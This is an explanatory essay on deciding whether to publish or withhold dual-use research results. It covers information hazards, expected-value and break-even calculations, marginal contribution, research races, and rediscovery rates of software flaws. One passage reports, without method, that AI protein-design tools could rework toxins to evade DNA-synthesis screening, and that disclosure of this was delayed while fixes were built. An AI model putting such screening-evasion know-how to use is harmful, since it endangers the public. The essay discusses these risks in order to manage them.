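# When to withhold a research result that could be misused: the decision theory

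## The choice a researcher faces and the terms needed to describe it

Some research results can both help people and be used to hurt them, and a researcher who finds one has to decide what to do with it. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas imagines a scientist in 2030, when doctors treat some cancers and infections with specially designed viruses that are expensive and hard to make. The scientist finds a cheap way to make them on outdated equipment that laboratories everywhere own, including those in poor countries. If she publishes, the treatments could reach people who could not otherwise afford them. But armies and terrorist groups own the same equipment, and one malicious user could start an epidemic that devastates humanity. Douglas thinks it is arguably unclear whether she ought to publish.

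Douglas calls the researcher's quandary the dual-use problem and defines it by four conditions. First, someone must choose between two or more courses of action that affect whether a piece of science is created or spread. Second, the science has both good and bad uses. Third, any option that makes the good uses more likely also makes the bad uses more likely. Fourth, given that trade-off and any other relevant considerations, it is unclear which option is morally right.

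The third condition matters most, because plenty of knowledge has some conceivable bad use and nobody agonises over it. A dual-use result is troubling when enabling the good use also makes the harmful one more likely. If the scientist could get the treatments to patients without helping terrorists, she would no longer have a problem. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) describes this as escaping the problem. The alternative is to resolve it by working out how people are likely to use the knowledge and then judging whether to go ahead.

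The fourth condition leaves room for considerations other than how the result might be used. A scientist may have promised her funder to publish, or may think knowledge valuable in itself. A journal editor with a manuscript or a government considering censorship can face the same problem. It can come up before an experiment, when the question is whether to create the knowledge, or afterward, when the question is whether to spread it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that people decide better before the work starts. The scientist in the story already has the result, so she has missed that chance.

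### Between publishing and silence

Douglas starts with the familiar phrase "dual-use dilemma" but drops it because a dilemma has exactly two options, and real choices usually have more. A researcher with a finished result can publish all of it, publish it later, publish it with parts missing, give it to a few people, or tell nobody.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a project that used two of these options, delay and sharing with a few. Microsoft's researchers found that AI protein-design tools could rework known toxins so that the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order failed to recognise them. They spent ten months in confidence with outside partners developing fixes, and delayed public disclosure until the fixes were in wide use. When the paper came out in *Science* in October 2025, they shared the sensitive data and code only with approved applicants. Applicants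 must give their identity and purpose to a non-profit organisation, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.

Lewis and colleagues give an example of redaction. In 2013, a team identified what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The team published the finding but left out the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from bad actors, but also from groups that might have developed a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the claim that the antitoxins failed.

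So withholding a result, even partially, is not automatically the safe choice. Lewis and colleagues reject the idea that openness and safety are opposite ends of a single scale. The danger of a fact depends partly on who is likely to get hold of it. A rogue state may have the money and skill to use something that would be useless to a lone terrorist.

*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes a 1985 directive that left American researchers with open publication or classification and "nothing in between". More recent advice tends to favour options between the two. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, recommends redaction, delayed release and tiered access, but rates the supporting evidence as the author's own synthesis rather than expert consensus.

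Douglas points out that having more options does not remove the problem. In the hard cases, any step that advances the good uses also advances the bad ones.

### What kind of silence?

The scientist is worried about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm or enables somebody to do harm. False information can also kill people, but the remedy is to correct it, which is impossible when the information is a recipe that works. Because the definition includes information that might spread, an unpublished result in a desk drawer is already a hazard if someone can steal it.

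A result can be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing. Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways knowledge does harm, and he deliberately left aside how those harms compare with the benefits.

His catalogue is long, but three entries matter most here, because they call for different kinds of silence.

A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The researcher can discuss the finding while withholding the details.

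An idea hazard is an idea that can help someone cause harm even when it is shared without details. Bostrom's example is the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Redacting the details of a paper does little against an idea hazard, because the dangerous part is the sentence in the abstract that reports success. The researcher would have to keep the existence of the result secret.

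An attention hazard can come from information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for a good one, and anyone who points out a promising one shortens the search. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own bioterror programme. Even when there is no secret paper to withhold, as in that case, people can limit which dangers they emphasise in talks and press releases, and how vividly they describe them.

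A clumsy attempt to hide a result can also attract attention, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the result is worth having. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The three hazards could be separated in a case from 2026. Babbush and Neven (2026), at Google, announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth as many physical qubits (the machine's basic hardware units) as previously estimated. People who run those systems needed to know this to plan their move to safer cryptography, but attackers would have wanted the method. So the team published the estimate, withheld the method, and supplied a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic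 construction that lets outsiders check a claim without learning the information that supports it.

This is an ingenious treatment for a data hazard, but it did nothing about the idea hazard, because everyone now knew that a more efficient attack existed, and it may have made the attention hazard worse. Craig Gidney, who had found the key improvement himself, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that about two months after the announcement, a researcher in France, André Schrottenloher, posted a method that matched Gidney's. Gidney thinks that announcing a solution and refusing to share it attracts a lot of people to the problem, and that people sometimes solve a problem because they know it has an answer. It is hard to tell how much either effect mattered here, because the team's own earlier papers contained the main technique and Schrottenloher had read them.

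### Probability and expected value

The scientist in Douglas's story has to guess how likely events are that have never happened, so she cannot look up how often her discovery has led to an epidemic. Probability here means degree of belief, or how confident a person is that something will happen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains a traditional way to measure how likely a person thinks an event is, using a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the person would as readily buy the ticket as sell it at 30 cents, their probability for the event is 30%. Two people with different information can reasonably name different prices, and a person who is very unsure may have only a range of prices in mind.

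A person's degrees of belief can still be inconsistent with one another. Suppose someone spends 30 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if there is an epidemic, and 80 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if there is not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so this person spends $1.10 to receive $1 and loses ten cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many think the sure loss shows that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability.

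Expected value combines probabilities with stakes. It is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Douglas illustrates it with a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $5 on tails:

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × (−$5) = $2.50

The gamble is worth $2.50 on average, though no single toss pays that amount. Refusing it is worth $0, so the rule of choosing the higher expected value favours accepting. Douglas applies the same arithmetic to a research project, with lives in place of dollars. The sum includes the value to everyone affected, so what a famous paper would do for the author's career matters very little.

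The right choice depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are, as well as on how they rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella. If carrying it is instead worth 4, a dry walk without it 8, and a soaking 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving it at home is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, which is more than 4, so the walker should leave it. Similarly, the scientist has to estimate roughly how many times worse an epidemic would be than a missing treatment, because knowing only that it would be worse is not much help.

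### What happens otherwise, and who is racing

If you refuse the bet in the coin toss, nothing happens. Withholding a result is rarely like that, because somebody else may make the same discovery next year. A researcher who publishes is therefore, in Douglas's words, "replacing one gamble with another".

To compare the two gambles, the scientist needs a counterfactual. Philosophers use the word for statements about hypothetical possibilities, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example that if cats could talk, they would complain a lot. The one she needs describes what would happen if she did not publish.

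Suppose that if a player refuses the coin bet, there is an 80% chance that someone else will toss the coin on the player's behalf, for the same stakes. Refusing is now worth 0.8 × $2.50 = $2.00, so accepting adds only 50 cents. If the toss instead had an expected value of minus $2.50, refusing would save only 50 cents. In both cases, the player's choice accounts for a fifth of the bet's expected value. For a publication, the corresponding share is its marginal contribution, *m*, which runs from 0, when others would supply the result anyway, to 1, when nobody else would. A low *m* reduces both the good and the harm that a researcher can do by publishing.

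The harm in the 2030 story comes from someone who wants to cause it, but well-meaning people in a hurry can also cause harm. A race is a contest in which rivals gain by being first and so are tempted to drop precautions that slow them down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had teams developing AI in mind, but note that the model can apply to other technologies where the first to arrive has a large advantage. When one team drops some precautions, its rivals see this and drop some of theirs, and this can continue until the winner is taking very large risks.

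There is evidence from ordinary science that competition makes researchers less careful. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied a public archive of protein structures that gives each structure an objective quality score. Scientists competed more over the structures that looked most promising at the outset, finished them faster, and produced lower-quality work. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition itself lowered the quality. Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving the poor structures at between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. The study concerns quality rather than safety, so it supports only the part of the model in which hurry reduces care.

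A publication can start a race by showing that a prize is within reach, or speed up a race already under way. The race probability, *r*, is the researcher's degree of belief that such a race is under way or will start.

### The order of the questions

With these terms the decision breaks up into smaller questions, which are easier to take in order:

1. On the researcher's best estimates, does publishing or withholding have the higher expected value?
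2. How much does the result add to what others would find anyway?
3. How likely is a race, and what would publication do to it?
4. Does the result help the danger more, or the protection against it?
5. How far can the researcher trust these estimates, and is it worth waiting to learn more?
6. Who else has the result or could reach it, and what will they do?
7. Which form of disclosure keeps most of the benefit for the least harm?

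The first question sets up the expected-value calculation and shows which numbers could change its result, and the next three supply those numbers. The form of disclosure comes last because it depends on where the danger lies. A researcher who does not yet know whether the danger is in the details or in the bare idea cannot tell whether leaving out the details would help. Sometimes the researcher must then return to the first question, because a redacted paper has its own expected value.

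## Comparing the expected value of publishing and withholding

Douglas turns the idea of expected value into a procedure with five steps:

1. List the outcomes that each course of action could lead to.
2. Combine those outcomes into possible states of the world.
3. Give each state a value and a probability.
4. Use these to calculate the expected value of each course of action.
5. Choose the course with the highest expected value.

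Douglas applies it to the case of a scientist who is deciding whether to start a project that would probably show how to make an influenza virus spread through the air between people. The knowledge could lead to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, or to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. Douglas supposes that if the project goes ahead, the vaccine has a probability of 0.5 and the attack a probability of 0.05. He also assumes that each can happen only once, that nothing else matters morally, and that nobody else would ever discover the method. He admits that parts of this are implausible. The arithmetic would be the same if the scientist already had the result and were deciding whether to publish it.

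The vaccine may or may not arrive, and the attack may or may not happen, which makes four states:

| State | Probability | Lives saved minus lives lost | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 5,000 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0 | 0 |

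(Douglas's chapter misprints the last multiplication as 0.5 × 0.05, but gives the correct answer, 0.475.)

The last column adds up to −2,500, while abandoning the project is worth 0. Abandoning it is therefore the better choice under this procedure, even though there is a 95% chance that no attack would follow.

There is a shorter way to get the same number:

0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500

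The shortcut works because the value of having both a vaccine and an attack is the sum of their separate values. If the vaccine would protect half the victims of the attack, the third state would be worth 5,000 − 50,000 = −45,000, and the project's expected value would rise to −1,250. The shortcut leaves out this protection, which is why Douglas has the scientist list whole states of the world.

### How likely would an attack have to be?

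The scientist probably has no good way to tell whether the chance of an attack is 5%. But she can work out how high it would have to be for the project to stop being worthwhile. Call that probability *p*. At the break-even point, the expected harm equals the expected benefit:

*p* × 100,000 = 0.5 × 5,000

*p* = 0.025

Publishing and withholding have equal expected value at the break-even probability, which here is 2.5%. The scientist needs a more precise estimate only if her range includes that value. If she thinks the probability is between 4% and 6%, her decision is the same anywhere in the range. A range of 1% to 5% includes the break-even probability, so she should spend her time narrowing it.

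The break-even point rests on her other guesses, of course. If the vaccine would save 10,000 lives, it doubles to 0.05.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, made this kind of calculation for science as a whole. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let terrorists engineer pandemics sooner. Clancy put the gains and losses in comparable units and found that, leaving aside the possibility that civilisation ends, faster science does more good than harm if the new dangers add less than about 0.15% a year to expected mortality. He compared this threshold with forecasts from a tournament that included both subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term predictions. By his estimate, the experts expected about 20 times as many deaths as the superforecasters did, but both groups' forecasts were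 well below the threshold.

Once Clancy included extinction, the answer did depend on which group to believe, because the experts' estimate was about 140 times the superforecasters'. It also depended on how much the long-run future is worth. A break-even calculation can't settle such disagreements, but it can show which ones affect the answer.

The 0.5 chance of a vaccine deserves as much suspicion as the 0.05 chance of an attack. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, points out that a published result does not protect anyone by itself. Companies have to develop and manufacture a vaccine, regulators have to check it, and health workers have to get it to people. If four groups each had an 80% chance of doing their part, independently of one another, the chance that all four would do so is only about 41%. A lone attacker may need far less cooperation. (A state weapons programme is another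 matter. Evans notes that the Soviet one involved numerous laboratories, factories and government bodies.)

### When withholding is also a gamble

So far, the alternative to the project has been a world in which nothing happens. If someone else may produce the result, the scientist is choosing between two gambles, and the difference between them is:

(change in chance of benefit × benefit) − (change in chance of harm × harm)

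Each change is the probability if she publishes minus the probability if she withholds. If the answer is positive, publishing has the higher expected value.

Douglas gives no numbers for this version, so take the following as an illustration. Suppose that without this scientist, the vaccine would still have a probability of 0.3 and the attack a probability of 0.045. Then:

(0.5 − 0.3) × 5,000 − (0.05 − 0.045) × 100,000 = 1,000 − 500 = +500

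The project's expected value is still −2,500 lives, measured against a world with no vaccine and no attack. But abandoning the project no longer guarantees that world. If the scientist abandons it, the expected value is 0.3 × 5,000 − 0.045 × 100,000 = −3,000 lives, so the project that looked worse than abandonment by 2,500 lives now looks better by 500.

The expected value of the earlier coin toss could not change sign in this way, because the player accounted for a fifth of both the winnings and the losses, which only made the answer smaller. In the virus example, the scientist accounts for two-fifths of the chance of a vaccine but only a tenth of the chance of an attack. A researcher may therefore need two values of *m*, one for the good uses and one for the bad.

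The reversal can also go against publication. Suppose a different project gives the vaccine a probability of 0.5 and the attack a probability of 0.01. Compared with a world in which neither would happen, the project saves an expected 2,500 − 1,000 = 1,500 lives on net. But suppose several companies are already close to the vaccine, so that without the project the vaccine has a probability of 0.45 and the attack 0.005. The project then adds 0.05 × 5,000 = 250 expected lives saved and 0.005 × 100,000 = 500 expected lives lost, a net loss of 250.

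The harm can also arise naturally if the researcher does nothing. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016), written for the US National Institutes of Health, considers research that makes viruses more contagious or more harmful. In its invented example, doing no research leaves a 10% chance that a flu virus evolves into a pandemic strain and kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. Research might lead to better control measures and cut that figure to 7 million. But it also creates a 1.1% chance that an accident or an attack starts a pandemic, possibly with a strain more dangerous than would have evolved naturally, which adds 2.66 million expected deaths. The total with research is 9.66 million, 340,000 fewer than without it.

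Expected value favors the research by only a thin margin. Selgelid puts the chance of a pandemic with the more dangerous strain at 0.1%. If it were 0.12%, with everything else in proportion, the research would have a lower expected value than the alternative.

A scientist usually has options besides publishing and withholding, and the outcome of each is uncertain. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that risky virus experiments should be credited only with benefits that safer research could not deliver. They take this principle from the Nuremberg Code, a founding document of medical ethics, under which an experiment on people should yield results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study".

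The expected-value procedure leads to much the same conclusion by including the safer research among the options. Suppose that in the virus example, a safer project would give the vaccine a 0.45 chance and leave the probability of an attack at 0.045. Its expected value is 2,250 − 4,500 = −2,250, which is better than both the risky project, at −2,500, and doing nothing, at −3,000. A scientist who compared only the risky project with doing nothing would have wrongly chosen the risky project.

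### Using the same baseline for benefits and harms

It is easy to misuse the two-gamble formula by measuring the benefits against one baseline and the harms against another.

Counting either the benefits or the harms in full, and the other only at the margin, gives the wrong value for a project even if every number used is correct. For the project that was worth +500, an enthusiast might count the whole 0.5 chance of a vaccine but only the increase in the chance of an attack, since the attack was almost as likely anyway. That gives 2,500 − 500 = +2,000. A critic might count only the increase in the chance of a vaccine, since other people would probably have found it, but the whole 0.05 chance of an attack. That gives 1,000 − 5,000 = −4,000.

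In this case the enthusiast's estimate at least has the right sign. For the project actually worth −250, the same method again gives +2,000.

The enthusiast's error in a written justification is to claim that publishing does little harm because bad actors already have the information, while also claiming that defenders would have nothing without publication. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can influence what AI search tools cite, gives reasons of this kind. It discounts the danger because companies already sell the relevant know-how, and says that withholding the measurements would deprive researchers and policymakers of the evidence they need.

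That may well be right. Someone can sell a trick without measuring how well it works, so the measurements could be new to defenders even if attackers already know the trick. But we should still check whether defenders could also buy or observe what attackers can. As planned, the study also omits the templates and tools that would most directly help a manipulator, which further reduces the expected harm.

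An expected-value comparison should apply doubts about a result's usefulness equally to its benefits and its risks. Selgelid reports that critics of the influenza experiments questioned whether findings in ferrets would carry over to humans. Two defenders of the research replied that if this is a reason to doubt the benefits, it is also a reason to doubt the risks.

People debating whether AI developers should release their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, call part of this calculation "marginal risk". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as the risk that a release adds to what society already faces. A report from the NTIA, a US government agency, sets out to analyse marginal risks and marginal benefits together, as the formula requires.

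The safety report also warns that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if the marginal risk of each seems acceptable. Ten publications that each raise the chance of an attack by 0.005 raise it by 0.05 in total, which was enough to rule out the project in Douglas's original example.

I think marginal reasoning is sound despite this apparent objection. If each release adds more benefit than harm, given all the releases before it, then the whole series does too. People go wrong when they approve a release because its added risk is small, without asking whether its added benefit is even smaller.

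### Objections to the calculation

Douglas considers six objections to his procedure. Two concern uncertainty and aversion to risk. The others are that no scale can measure everything that matters, that people's estimates are biased, that the calculation takes too much effort, and that a scientist is less responsible for what terrorists do than for what she does herself.

Lives saved minus lives lost is a crude measure because it ignores illness and the privacy that people would lose to new security measures after an attack. Some economists and philosophers doubt that anyone can meaningfully add up the wellbeing of different people, and others think that fair distribution matters as well as the total.

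Douglas recommends using the best scale available and treating the result as an imperfect indicator. The scientist could count quality-adjusted life-years, which measure both length of life and health, and then ask whether anything left out is important enough to override the result. Douglas has no formula for that last step, but he points out that any other method would also require it.

Comparing risks and benefits is even harder in practice because they are often expressed in different forms. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) describes a US government-commissioned study of risky virus research that quantified the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words. The paper calls this an "apples-to-oranges" comparison. Accidents are easier to quantify because they follow a fairly predictable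 chain of events and there are some records of how often laboratories fail, whereas nobody can predict what a discovery will lead to in the same way.

They propose putting a price on the risk. An insurer or a panel of experts would estimate the expected damage, and the funder would add it to the cost of the grant. Reviewers are already used to weighing vague scientific promise against a definite cost, and they could keep doing so with a more accurate one.

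This would help a funder more than a researcher with a finished paper, because the government's study did not quantify the danger from the information the research produced, which is the danger that matters for publication. The researcher may have no numbers for either side of her comparison. A break-even calculation is still useful, because she can ask whether any plausible number would change her mind.

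**Bias.** People tend to overestimate the chance of events they can easily picture, and to care too little about the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. They may also skew their estimates in their own favour. Evans adds that scientists are likely to give too much weight to goods close to them, such as their enjoyment of the work, compared with distant harm to strangers.

All of this is also true of people who rely on intuition. Douglas thinks writing the numbers down may make a bias easier to spot. Farquhar and colleagues agree that explicit estimates, even very uncertain ones, are better than implicit ones, because other people can then see what they disagree about.

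If scientists were known to underestimate disasters even when they tried not to, Douglas would allow a correction that gives the worst outcomes extra weight. In the project worth +500, the marginal benefit was 1,000 lives and the marginal harm was 500, so doubling the weight on the harm would bring the total to zero, and a larger correction would reverse the decision. Someone would have to justify the size of the correction, and that judgment could also be biased.

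A careful assessment takes time, money and expertise that people could use for something else. It can also be unpleasant, as it would be for a journal editor who believes in academic freedom but concludes that she must censor a paper. These burdens can outweigh the benefits of assessment even if it leads to the best decision every time.

Douglas answers with a distinction that consequentialists, who judge actions by their consequences, have long drawn. A standard of rightness is what makes a choice right, while a decision procedure is how someone actually chooses. The right choice could be the one with the highest expected value even if trying to calculate expected values is a poor way to find it.

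An editor might send any paper about a dangerous pathogen to a panel of security experts and treat every other paper normally, without ever calculating an expected value. Her rule may nevertheless lead to good choices in nearly all cases, with a small fraction of the effort. Expected value is still the standard for judging whether her rule is better or worse than another. To make that comparison, somebody has to work through at least a few cases in detail, including some papers that she didn't send to the panel.

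**Responsibility.** If terrorists use a scientist's paper to kill people, she has not killed anyone, and many ethical theories treat this as important. One might say that she allowed the deaths rather than caused them, that she foresaw them without intending them, or that the attackers are the main wrongdoers.

Douglas leaves open whether these differences matter. He suggests treating expected value as a default and requiring a sound argument for any departure, since everyone should agree that the size and likelihood of the outcomes matter. Anyone with such an argument can include it in the calculation as a weight. In the original example, the expected benefit was 2,500 lives and the expected harm was 5,000, so the project would come out ahead only if the scientist gave each victim of an attack less than half the weight of each person the vaccine saves.

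Naming the weight is useful because "I'm not the one who would do it" can otherwise excuse a harm of any size. Douglas compares the scientist with an arms manufacturer who doesn't intend customers to misuse the weapons and isn't directly responsible if they do. Most people think the manufacturer should still consider who is buying. The scientist also can't take full credit for the vaccine while disowning the attack simply because it depends on other people's choices, since the vaccine depends on them too. To treat the two differently, she has to rely on what she intended or on the wrongness of the terrorists' actions.

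### Can scientists leave misuse to policymakers?

A scientist might accept everything so far but say that the calculation is somebody else's job. Douglas uses the term "scientific isolationism" for this kind of view, which holds that people may make decisions about science without morally assessing how others are likely to use the resulting knowledge. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

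Douglas thinks the best argument for excusing individual scientists from considering misuse appeals to a division of moral labour. A defence lawyer fights for her client and relies on the legal system to keep trials generally fair. Similarly, scientists could pursue knowledge while governments and expert bodies deal with misuse. Scientists and regulators would then avoid duplicating each other's work, and people who understand security would make the judgments about it. One agency could also assess a whole type of research at once instead of starting from scratch with each paper.

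Douglas's first reply is that scientists can rely on the division of labour, as lawyers rely on judges, only if regulators are doing their share, and he doubts that they are. Research ethics committees mostly look at how scientists treat the people they study, and most funders do not consider misuse.

Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals in which none reported ever having refused a paper on biosecurity grounds. This could mean that dangerous papers are rare, or that authors hold them back themselves, but it gives a scientist little reason to assume that a journal will catch her mistake. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes oversight for concentrating on research that officials already know might be worrying and giving very little attention to other work. Unexpected dangers are more likely to turn up in that other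 work.

Douglas also doubts that even excellent regulators would relieve scientists of the responsibility to consider misuse. Having scientists make a quick assessment whenever there is a clear and severe risk would take very little more work than having them never think about misuse, because such cases are rare, and it might prevent a catastrophe. It is hard to see how never thinking about misuse could be more efficient. So the argument shows at most that scientists may ignore misuse in the majority of cases, and the case of the scientist with the virus isn't one of those.

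A scientist doesn't have to do all of the forecasting herself. Douglas imagines a specialist agency that would advise scientists on how people are likely to use different kinds of knowledge. The scientist would still have to predict what her project might reveal and decide whether to trust the agency's advice.

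## Estimating how much the result adds to what others would find anyway

Many of the discoveries of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, were still unknown when he died. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, other scientists later rediscovered them. A researcher who withholds a result usually only delays it, so the marginal contribution of publishing, *m*, is mostly that other people can use the result sooner. She needs to estimate how much sooner, and what would have changed in the meantime.

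Delaying a harmful use usually helps most by giving others time to prepare a defence. Suppose hospitals and vaccine makers need three years to prepare for a new virus. If nobody else would find the researcher's method for ten years, withholding it gives them time to finish. If a rival laboratory is six months behind, withholding it delays attackers by only six months, and they could still have the method two and a half years before the defence is ready.

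### How long silence holds

Suppose other people would find the result at a steady yearly rate, λ (the Greek letter lambda). If λ is 0.2, the chance that somebody finds it on a given day is about 0.2/365. Silence lasts for T years only if nobody finds the result on any of the days in between, so the daily chances of no discovery multiply together:

(1 − λ/365)^(365 × T) ≈ e^(−λT)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and the average wait for rediscovery is 1/λ years.

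In the example of the three-year defence, the chance that the result stays secret long enough is e^(−0.6), or about 55%, if λ = 0.2. If λ = 1, which means the researcher's rivals are on average one year behind her, the chance falls to e^(−3), or about 5%.

These percentages can serve as *m* for the harmful uses if an attacker who gets the result at any time before the defence is ready would do the same damage. If the damage grows with the time that attackers have the result, even a silence that fails early is worth something. The average share of the T years that silence covers is:

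(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

That comes to about 75% of the three dangerous years at λ = 0.2, and 32% at λ = 1.

The good uses of a result can last for a different length of time than the harmful ones. Suppose the same result would also give patients a treatment that helps them for twenty years, until something better replaces it. Setting T = 20 in the second formula shows that publication now accounts for about 25% of the treatment's benefit at λ = 0.2 and 5% at λ = 1. So at λ = 0.2 the researcher could be responsible for a quarter of the good and more than half of the harm, although the same rivals would otherwise supply both. This is one way that a researcher can need separate values of *m* for the good and the harm.

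All of this assumes that somebody is working on the defence while the result is withheld. If the defenders learn of the danger only when a paper comes out, their three years start then, and the researcher has delayed the dangerous period without shortening it.

λ can be estimated by adding up the discovery rates of rival scientists. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) does this in its model, which assumes a steady rate of discovery for problems that have no known method of solution. Four groups that would each find a result at a rate of 0.05 a year have a combined λ of 0.2.

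The number of rivals can change, though. A researcher who finds something, says nothing and visibly leaves the subject may encourage someone else to start working on it. Bergstrom and colleagues give an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol could each try to decipher prehistoric symbols. Alice has the most resources and Carol the fewest. While Alice and Bob are working on the problem, Carol stays out, because she would probably lose and would not recover the cost of starting. On the same figures, if Alice visibly gave up, joining would become worthwhile for Carol. Bob and Carol's combined rate of solving the problem would then be 1.8 per unit of time, compared with 1 for Bob alone.

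### Evidence from software flaws

Some of the best measurements of rediscovery come from computer security, where governments face a similar choice. An American agency that finds a flaw in a widely used program can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep quiet and use it for spying. Keeping quiet is riskier if somebody else is likely to find the same flaw.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained records of 207 "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the public and the makers, from a private group that looks for them and writes code to exploit them. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* divides the years from 2002 to 2016 into intervals and counts how many of the group's secret flaws other people had found and disclosed by the end of each one. It then removes those, adds the group's new finds, and repeats the count. Outsiders found 5.7% of the stock in the median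 year. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full fourteen years.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rediscovery rates using different records. It covered 2,679 reports of serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

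| Estimate | Chance of rediscovery in a year | Chance that silence holds for three years at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon, private stock | 5.7% | 84% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 71% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 48% |

RAND measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled private group had already found, and those flaws were probably harder to find than most, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker. Many companies pay for such reports, which attracts more searchers. Searchers also watch one another. When a well-known expert finds a flaw in a program, others search the same program, so their discoveries are not fully independent.

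Both methods can also miss rediscoveries. RAND could not see what other secret groups knew, so it did not count rediscoveries by an enemy who kept quiet. Herr and colleagues could see only what people reported, and people have little reason to report a flaw after the maker has fixed it. Incomplete records can also hide rediscoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

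Some errors went in the other direction. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier admitted that an earlier version of their paper had counted both duplicates from Google's automatic testing system and repeat reports from the same person.

Even within one dataset, the estimate depends heavily on which summary is used. Ablon also gives the average life of a secret flaw as 6.9 years. At a steady rate, λ is 1/6.9, or about 0.145 per year, and a flaw has a 65% chance of lasting three years. The 5.7% figure gives 84%. Part of the gap may be because 5.7% is a median, which a few years with many rediscoveries would hardly move.

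The rate of rediscovery is not steady either. Other people had rediscovered 13.9% of the Android flaws after one month and 20.2% after three, but only 21.6% after six. Some of this levelling off must come from fixes, because people stop reporting a flaw once it is fixed. But searchers also find the easy flaws quickly, which leaves mostly hard ones, so a flaw that has stayed secret for a year is more likely than a new one to stay secret for the next year.

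A researcher who cannot tell whether her result is easy or hard to find should calculate the chance that nobody else will find it in each case, then average the chances, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. Suppose she thinks λ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1. The chance that nobody else finds the result within three years is 5% if λ is 1 and 74% if it is 0.1, which averages to about 40%. Averaging λ first, to 0.55, would give 19%, which is too low. If the three years pass and nobody has found the result, she can be about 94% confident that it was the hard kind.

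### Evidence from science

Scientists have known for centuries that several people can make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called such discoveries "multiples" and thought that all scientific discoveries are multiples in principle, even those that only one person made.

This does not mean that *m* is always close to zero. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the word "inevitable" with care. A list of multiples includes the people who succeeded, but usually nobody knows how many others worked on the same problem and failed. We therefore cannot tell from the list how many capable people it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. Merton warned that if a funder cut the number of groups on a problem to one, a discovery that had looked inevitable might not happen for a long while.

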